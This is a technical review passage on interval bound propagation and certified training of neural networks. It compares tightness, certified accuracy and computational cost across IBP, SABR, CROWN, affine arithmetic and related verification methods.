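A network with a tightness of 0.03 would be nearly impossible to certify with IBP. Certified-training papers usually report results from a stronger verifier. Mao and colleagues used MN-BaB, which tracks relations between neurons and, when its bounds are still too wide, splits the problem into one case where an unstable neuron is on and one where it is off.

With this kind of verifier, the networks with the tightest bounds don't have the highest certified accuracy. At ε = 2/255, IBP-R had the highest certified accuracy in the first table, 62.0%, although its IBP bounds were about 30 times too wide. IBP training gave almost exact bounds but a certified accuracy of 51.3%. A network can't be certified on an image it misclassifies, and the IBP-trained network misclassified 37% of the test images.

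Mao and colleagues trained a CNN7 with SABR at the same ε, lowering λ step by step from 1, where SABR is equivalent to IBP training. Standard and certified accuracy both improved until λ reached 0.4, where tightness fell below 0.5.

Whether the extra tightness from interval training raises or lowers certified accuracy depends on the size of the perturbation. In the three-layer network, it lowered certified accuracy at ε up to 0.005 and raised it from 0.01 upwards. In the four-layer network at 8/255, SABR and IBP reached about 31% certified accuracy, three to four points more than COLT and IBP-R.

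Some tightness seems to be necessary for certification. Melis and colleagues trained CNN7 networks adversarially and tried to certify them with a current verifier, α,β-CROWN. It could not prove any of the networks robust on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image. COLT and IBP-R networks have loose bounds compared with IBP-trained networks, but their bounds are roughly 8 to 33 times tighter than those of adversarially trained networks, and verifiers can prove them robust on many images.

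The IBP loss is a poor substitute for tightness in such comparisons. Mao and colleagues found that networks trained at a very small ε had a low IBP loss at that ε despite their low tightness, because any box stays small if it starts small enough. They also found that adding layers to networks with the IBP initialisation of Shi and colleagues slightly lowered the IBP loss, measured at initialisation, while tightness fell exponentially.

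### Why wide networks do better after training

Wider networks start out looser, but Mao and colleagues found that they usually end up with a higher certified accuracy. The effect is large in a fully connected network with six hidden layers, which they trained with IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.1:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Tightness after training | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
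| 100 | 0.871 | 85.70% | 67.71% |
| 200 | 0.857 | 88.42% | 73.77% |
| 400 | 0.803 | 90.31% | 79.89% |

By the formula for random ReLU networks, the bounds at initialisation are about 30,000 times too wide with 100 neurons per layer and about 2 million times too wide with 400. After training, these factors are only about 1.15 and 1.25, so the widest network loses little to its looser bounds and can use its extra neurons to fit the data.

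Theorem 3.10 gives one reason why narrow layers are a problem for boxes in particular. Image data often varies in far fewer directions than there are pixels. If data with d coordinates lies in a subspace of only k dimensions, one linear layer can compress each data point to k numbers and a second can restore it exactly. These layers can't restore an input box exactly, because the box extends in all d directions, including those in which the data never varies.

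Mao and colleagues calculate how much a box with equal radii widens when the subspace is random and d is large. The smallest box around the true outputs is wider than the input box by a factor of

√(2/π) · m(k) ≈ √(2k/π),

where m(k) is again the average length of a vector of k standard normal numbers. The layer-wise box is wider by a factor of 2k/π. For k = 100, these factors are about 8 and 64, so IBP overestimates the width about eightfold. This is 1/τ(100), the same factor as for two random linear layers with 100 hidden neurons. Even exact bounds would leave the restored box eight times as wide as the original. If the middle layer has all d neurons, it can pass the input on unchanged and neither box widens.

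The theorem covers reconstruction, which a classifier doesn't need to do, and it applies only where a layer is narrower than the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, while the large fully connected layer of the CNN7 receives 32,768. Only the network's last hidden layer, with about 500 neurons, is clearly narrower than the input. The theorem therefore explains why a very narrow layer would hurt, but not why doubling the width of layers that are already wide helps.

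A comparison with depth suggests another reason. Doubling the width of all six hidden layers in a CNN7 makes its initial bounds about 8 times looser and roughly quadruples the number of weights in most layers. Adding one more layer with 500 inputs per neuron makes the bounds about 13 times looser and adds only that layer's weights. Training has to undo this looseness through sign alignment, so for the same amount of alignment, extra width adds more capacity than extra depth.

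### Depth and width experiments

Mao and colleagues tested both changes with IBP training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. They measured each network's IBP-certified accuracy on the training images to see how well it could fit them under interval training.

Mao and colleagues first trained networks with 3 to 13 layers. Certified training accuracy rose up to 7 layers and then fell, although a deeper network could fit the data better. Tightness fell quickly up to 7 layers and then rose. They interpret the rise as stronger regularisation, meaning that deeper networks lose more of their capacity because training has to keep the bounds usable. These results are consistent with the popularity of seven-layer networks in certified training.

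They also varied the width of the CNN7 from half to 16 times the standard. Certified training accuracy rose throughout, with smaller gains at larger widths, while tightness gradually declined.

For test images, they trained standard and wider CNN7 networks and certified them with MN-BaB:

| Dataset and ε | Method | Width increase | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 4× | 98.83% → 98.86% | 98.10% → 98.23% |
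| MNIST, 0.1 | SABR | 4× | 98.99% → 98.99% | 98.20% → 98.32% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 4× | 97.44% → 97.66% | 93.26% → 93.35% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | SABR | 4× | 98.82% → 98.48% | 93.38% → 93.85% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 2× | 67.93% → 68.06% | 55.85% → 56.18% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 2× | 78.43% → 80.46% | 60.87% → 62.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 2× | 79.24% → 79.89% | 62.84% → 63.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 2× | 47.35% → 47.83% | 34.17% → 33.98% |
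| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 2× | 50.78% → 51.56% | 34.12% → 34.95% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 2× | 25.33% → 25.40% | 19.46% → 19.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 2× | 28.63% → 28.97% | 21.21% → 21.36% |

The added width improves certified accuracy in ten of the eleven rows, not in all settings as the paper states. The exception is IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where certified accuracy fell from 34.17% to 33.98%. The gains in the other rows range from 0.09 to 1.16 percentage points. The smaller gains amount to at most a few images per thousand, so the pattern across rows is better evidence than any single row. The differences are also much smaller in these convolutional networks than in the fully connected one, probably because the standard CNN7 is already wide.

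Kaulen and colleagues rechecked the choice of architecture in August 2026 by tuning networks with five, seven and nine layers, including a wide and a narrow CNN7, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. For each training method, they kept the settings that no other setting beat on both standard and certified accuracy. The wide CNN7 did very well across the whole range but was not always the best. With SABR, more than half of the kept settings used the standard CNN7, especially those with high certified accuracy. They note that their time limit of 300 seconds per image may have favoured the smaller networks, which are easier to verify.

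### Results in 2026

Recent papers on certified training compare methods by accuracy rather than tightness, but they do change the estimate of what tightness costs. The table lists results for CNN7 networks on CIFAR-10, with standard accuracy first and certified accuracy second:

| Method | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP, 2021 | 66.84% / 52.85% | 48.94% / 34.97% |
| IBP, retuned in 2026 | 71.40% / 55.54% | 52.59% / 35.09% |
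| SABR, 2022 | 79.24% / 62.84% | 52.38% / 35.13% |
| SABR, retuned in 2026 | 81.96% / 64.11% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned in 2026 | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
| AD-CERT, 2026 | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% |

The retuned results come from Kaulen and colleagues, who list several settings per method. MTL-IBP trains on a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the IBP loss. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, combines the IBP loss with a term that uses an adversarially trained network as a teacher. On attacked images, the new network learns to match the class probabilities that the teacher gives for the unperturbed originals.

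Better tuning recovered four to five points of the standard accuracy that IBP training had seemed to lose at ε = 2/255, without lowering certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues attribute much of this to more training on the ordinary loss, both before the interval loss begins and mixed with it afterwards. The accuracy gaps in this section's first table therefore partly reflect how well each method was tuned. But retuned SABR still has about 10 points higher standard accuracy than retuned IBP at this ε, and 8 to 9 points higher certified accuracy.

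In every benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues studied, the size of the propagated box was among the most important settings for SABR, as was the weight on the IBP loss for MTL-IBP. Melis and colleagues lowered the IBP weight in AD-CERT from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet. As the weight fell, standard accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. This is consistent with the verifier needing some tightness but not much.

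At ε = 8/255, the best certified accuracy in the table rose by less than one point between 2021 and 2026, compared with 12 points at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues found that plain IBP is still among the best methods at 8/255 when standard accuracy takes priority. SortNet, which uses a special architecture without ReLUs, had already certified 40.39% at this radius, so the small gain does not reflect a limit on neural networks in general.

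At 8/255, the ReLU networks are probably limited mostly by the functions they learn and only a little by loose bounds in the final proof. Melis and colleagues attacked their AD-CERT network with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and 36.69% of the test images withstood it. The verifier certified 35.84%, so at most 0.85% of the images could be robust but unproven. At 2/255 the same gap was 3.3 points. The teacher for 8/255, which has the same architecture, classified 73.55% of unperturbed images correctly, about 20 points more than the certified network, and withstood AutoAttack on 41.99%.

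Interval training can even improve robustness against attacks. De Palma and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10 at large radii, IBP training of relatively shallow networks with long schedules outperformed adversarial training with ten-step attacks.

### Narrower intervals for optimisation problems

Penalising interval widths is also useful outside classification. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, studies networks that replace a complicated function in an optimisation problem, such as the design of a chemical process. A solver uses mixed-integer programming to search for the input that gives the best output. Its equations include an on-or-off variable for each unstable neuron, with that neuron's bounds as constants. Wide bounds make the solver's estimates worse, so it has to examine more combinations of on-or-off values.

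Tsay adds the average IBP width of all hidden neurons to the training loss. The widths follow the |W| rule, so each training step needs only one extra pass through the network. Two other penalties push neurons towards being always on or always off, and reduce the error of the solver's simplified version of the network. With these penalties, solving was up to 10,000 times faster than with an unpenalised network, and accuracy remained competitive.

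The warmup penalty of Shi and colleagues is close to Tsay's penalty on hidden widths, although Tsay regards the latter as having no counterpart in certified training. The main difference is that Tsay's networks learn to match given numerical values, so they can't reduce their widths just by shrinking the outputs. The signed sum P − N for each input has to stay about right, so one way to lower P + N is to remove opposing paths, as in IBP training. However, a hidden interval can also become narrower through smaller weights in one layer and larger weights in the next, which would leave tightness unchanged.

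## What does it cost to keep the cancellation?

Interval training tightens the bounds by changing the weights, but a verifier has to work with fixed weights, so it can only change the calculation. For linear layers, it can get the exact radius, |W₂W₁|r, by multiplying the weight matrices before taking absolute values.

Multiplying the weight matrices first takes more work than IBP. With n neurons in every layer, IBP needs 2n² multiplications per layer. Merging two layers means multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes n³ multiplications with the standard method. With 500 neurons per layer, IBP needs 500,000 multiplications per layer and the merge needs 125 million.

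A verifier could avoid most of this work in a purely linear classifier. With ten classes, the last matrix has only ten rows, so multiplying from the output towards the input takes 10n² multiplications per layer, five times as many as IBP. The verifier could reuse the product for every input box. ReLUs rule out both shortcuts because the verifier also needs bounds on the hidden neurons, and those bounds change from image to image.

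### Merging layers around active neurons

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) describe the simplest method of this kind, improved interval arithmetic, in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. If a neuron's lower bound is above zero, its ReLU leaves its value unchanged throughout the box, so the method can multiply the weights before the ReLU by the weights after it.

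Their example has one input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden neurons, x + 2 and −x + 2, whose sum is the output. IBP bounds the neurons by [2, 3] and [1, 2] and the output by [3, 5]. Both neurons are always active, so merging the layers gives (x + 2) + (−x + 2), which is 4 for every input.

Usually only some neurons are always active. Split the second matrix W₂ into W_A, which keeps the columns of the always active neurons, and W_N, which keeps the other columns. The radius of the outputs is then

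|W_A W₁|r + |W_N|ρ,

where r is the input radius and ρ is the radius of the hidden values after the ReLU. Paths through active neurons can cancel each other, while IBP's rule still applies to the rest.

In a deeper network, the method splits the columns of the merged matrix in the same way at each earlier layer until it reaches the input. Bounding layer k takes about k matrix products, so bounding all d layers takes on the order of d² products. Seven layers of 500 neurons take 21 products, or 2.6 billion multiplications, compared with 3.5 million for IBP. The method also uses much more memory. Xiao and colleagues cut their training batches from 128 images to 16, and used plain IBP for their six-layer networks.

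They tested the bounds on networks with three hidden layers that classify handwritten digits. The table gives the average number of neurons in the third hidden layer, out of 100, that each method could not prove to be always on or always off:

| ε | Exact verifier | Improved interval arithmetic | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31.7 | 43.4 | 70.0 |
| 0.2 | 37.9 | 48.9 | 69.8 |
| 0.3 | 40.7 | 46.0 | 48.3 |

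All three counts agree in the first hidden layer, because IBP is exact there, and they differ by less than 2% in the second. In the third, improved interval arithmetic removes about 70% of IBP's excess at ε = 0.1 but only 30% at ε = 0.3. It would remove almost nothing in a deep untrained network, because nearly every neuron from the third layer on is unstable and W_A is empty.

### What an unstable ReLU leaves

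An unstable neuron's input h ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, so its ReLU is not linear over the whole box. To keep some of the cancellation, a method has to approximate the ReLU with a line and allow for the error. With s = u/(u − l), the ReLU's output is s·h plus an error between 0 and −s·l.

Take the earlier two-layer example again, with h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂, both inputs in [−1, 1], and a ReLU on each hidden neuron. Both neurons range over [−2, 2], so s is ½ and the errors e₁ and e₂ lie between 0 and 1. The output is

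z₁ = ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂) = ½(h₁ + h₂) + e₁ + e₂ = x₁ + e₁ + e₂,

which lies in [−1, 3]. The true range is [0, 2], and IBP gives [0, 4]. The two paths from x₂ have cancelled, as they should, but the two errors add up as if they were independent.

The linear approximation can also give wider bounds than IBP. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, and IBP returns its exact range over [−1, 1]. The linear approximation gives x plus the difference of two errors of up to ½, so its interval is [−1.5, 1.5]. There is no cancellation to recover in this case, so the approximation only adds error. A verifier can compute both intervals and keep the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound.

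### Carrying expressions forward

Affine arithmetic, also known as zonotope propagation, represents each neuron as a linear expression in the inputs. It writes each input as its centre plus its radius times a variable t between −1 and 1, and stores a list of coefficients for every neuron. An affine layer combines these lists exactly, and the method takes absolute values only to compute a neuron's interval. Each unstable ReLU adds its error as a new variable, so the lists get longer from layer to layer and the run time depends on how many neurons are unstable in the given box.

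For a neuron ranging over [−1, 1], the line above replaces ReLU(h) by h/2 + 1/4, with an error of up to 1/4. In *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again*, Krukowski and colleagues use a flatter line, h/4 + 3/8, with an error of up to 3/8. The flatter line gives the neuron a narrower range, [−1/4, 1] instead of [−1/2, 1], but it keeps less of the dependence on the inputs, so less can cancel later.

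Krukowski and colleagues also adapt doubleton arithmetic, which comes from solvers for differential equations. A doubleton is a set of points x + Cr + Qq, where r and q range over boxes. Cr holds the linear dependence on the inputs, and Qq holds the accumulated errors in a rotated coordinate system. New errors go into the existing box q instead of becoming new variables, which keeps the number of variables fixed but causes some wrapping. To limit the wrapping, the method multiplies the matrices that act on q together before applying the product to the box.

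### Substituting backward

CROWN works backwards from the output to the inputs. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden values and replaces each ReLU with a straight line that lies above or below it. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line where the weight is positive and the lower line where the weight is negative. Multiplying by the layer's weight matrix gives a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, and CROWN repeats these steps until only the inputs are left. It takes absolute values only once, at the end. In the example, the upper lines are ½h₁ + 1 and ½h₂ + 1, which add up to x₁ + 2, so the upper bound on z₁ is 3.

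The upper line is fixed, but any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower line. CROWN sets α to 0 or 1 by a rule. In LeCates and Wu's tool, α is 1 if u is at least as large as −l, as it is here. The lower bound on z₁ is then the minimum of h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁, which is −2, looser than IBP's bound of 0. The α-CROWN variant adjusts the slopes by gradient descent, and with both slopes at 0 its lower bound is also 0.

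A backward pass can draw these lines only if every ReLU's input already has an interval. Given those intervals, a pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). Getting good intervals takes longer. α-CROWN uses the linear bounds of one layer to compute the intervals for the next, so every hidden neuron needs its own backward pass, as described in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026).

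Fingerhut and colleagues list how the cost grows for κ layers of at most n neurons:

| Method | Order of cost |
|---|---|
| One forward pass (IBP takes about two) | n²κ |
| Zonotopes with q variables | n²qκ |
| CROWN | n³κ² |

Since q can be as large as the number of inputs plus the number of neurons, both kinds of linear bounds can take roughly nκ times as much computation as IBP, where nκ is the number of neurons in the network.

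### Affine and doubleton arithmetic in practice

Krukowski and colleagues compared IBP with their two methods on three convolutional networks for handwritten digits. They also tested the smallest of these designs on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, and a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons on 8 × 8 digit images. They trained each network with and without IBP, at radii from 0.0001 to 0.1.

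Krukowski and colleagues deliberately chose hard test boxes. They drew lines between images of different classes and centred the boxes on points near where the predicted class changes. They measured the widest interval among the output probabilities and averaged it over the boxes. For comparison, they recorded the range that 1,000 random points in each box produced.

The widths are plotted on a logarithmic scale, not tabulated. Affine and doubleton arithmetic gave almost the same widths, far below IBP's. Even at moderate radii, the IBP intervals reached a width of 1, covering every probability from 0 to 1. On the medium and large digit networks, affine arithmetic came close to the sampled range. The advantage over IBP was largest without IBP training and shrank as the training radius grew, as one would expect if training had removed the opposing paths.

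Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the sampling, because 1,000 random points typically cover only about a fifteenth of the true range of a linear function of 784 equally weighted inputs. The true widths lie between the two curves. The comparison shows that IBP is loose on these networks, but it leaves out CROWN, so it doesn't show that affine arithmetic is the best replacement.

Krukowski and colleagues compare run times only qualitatively. The computation required for doubleton arithmetic grows with the cube of the widest hidden layer's width, and the method was too slow even for the small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and the house-number images. Affine arithmetic was orders of magnitude faster on large networks, and they recommend it. Both methods run in a C++ library that accounts for rounding errors, so floating-point arithmetic does not invalidate their bounds.

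### IBP and linear bounds on the same network

*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* compares the methods on a decoder with 143,400 parameters that rebuilds CIFAR-10 images from a noisy radio signal. The task is to prove that the average pixel error stays below a threshold for all noise within given limits. The 700 test cases combine ten images, five noise levels, seven thresholds and two ways of describing the input. IBP proved none, while DeepPoly (equivalent to CROWN) and α-CROWN proved the same 211, taking about 0.1 seconds per query.

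Most of those proofs rely on a relationship between inputs that a box cannot represent. The receiver's estimate of the signal's phase is off by up to 10°, which rotates all 256 received symbols by the same unknown angle. When each symbol had its own interval, the bounds had to cover cases where the symbols rotate independently, and the linear bounds proved 19 cases. Adding the rotation to the network as an extra linear layer with two inputs preserved the shared angle in the bounds, and they proved 192. The decoder also needed training that limits how strongly it amplifies changes in its input, since even α-CROWN proved no cases without it.

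The result can go the other way when there is little to cancel. Fingerhut and colleagues timed the methods on their networks built from two monotone halves, where opposing paths meet only in the final subtraction:

| Layers | Method | Overestimation factor | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | IBP | 1.17 | 1.2 ms |
| 4 | CROWN | 1.13 | 13.7 ms |
| 4 | α-CROWN | 1.002 | 1,070 ms |
| 8 | IBP | 1.05 | 2.4 ms |
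| 8 | CROWN | 1.26 | 53.8 ms |
| 8 | α-CROWN | 1.002 | 4,330 ms |

At eight layers, CROWN takes 23 times as long as IBP and gives looser bounds, because its errors accumulate while IBP adds almost no error. Optimising the slopes removes nearly all of the remaining excess width, but takes about 1,800 times as long as IBP.

Forward and backward bounds can also differ greatly. On networks for aircraft collision avoidance, *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* reports an average width for the first output of 5,241 with zonotopes, a forward method that took 0.16 seconds, and 373 with α-CROWN, a backward method that took 3.1 seconds. The paper's own method solves a large optimisation problem for each bound and reduces the width to 93, but a single bound takes more than four minutes.

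### Why verifiers still start with IBP

Backward methods need intervals before they can begin, and IBP provides them with the least computation. LeCates and Wu's tool keeps the IBP interval of every neuron that IBP proves stable. These intervals can be looser than CROWN's, although LeCates and Wu say they are already as tight. In Xiao and colleagues' example, IBP gives [3, 5] for an output that always equals 4. The looseness does no harm here, because a backward pass uses the ends of the interval only for unstable neurons.

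The tool also offers CROWN-IBP, a variant that needs less computation because it takes all hidden intervals from IBP and runs a single backward pass from the output. The α-CROWN procedure for the radio decoder also starts from IBP intervals. The collision-avoidance study uses IBP intervals to remove neurons that are always off, which makes its optimisation problems smaller.

LeCates and Wu ran α-CROWN with 20 optimisation steps on image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. Each property took 13 seconds on average on a data-centre GPU, but on 40 CPU cores, 30 of the 200 properties did not finish within five minutes. A verifier can spend this long on a few hundred images, but training needs new bounds for every image at every step, which is one reason certified training still relies on IBP.

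Starting from intervals that are too wide makes stable neurons look unstable and increases the error terms of unstable ones. In the collision-avoidance networks, propagating more complicated shapes than boxes made the intervals 39% narrower than IBP's at the fifth hidden layer and 62% narrower at the sixth. Giving α-CROWN these tighter intervals made its output bounds about a third narrower.
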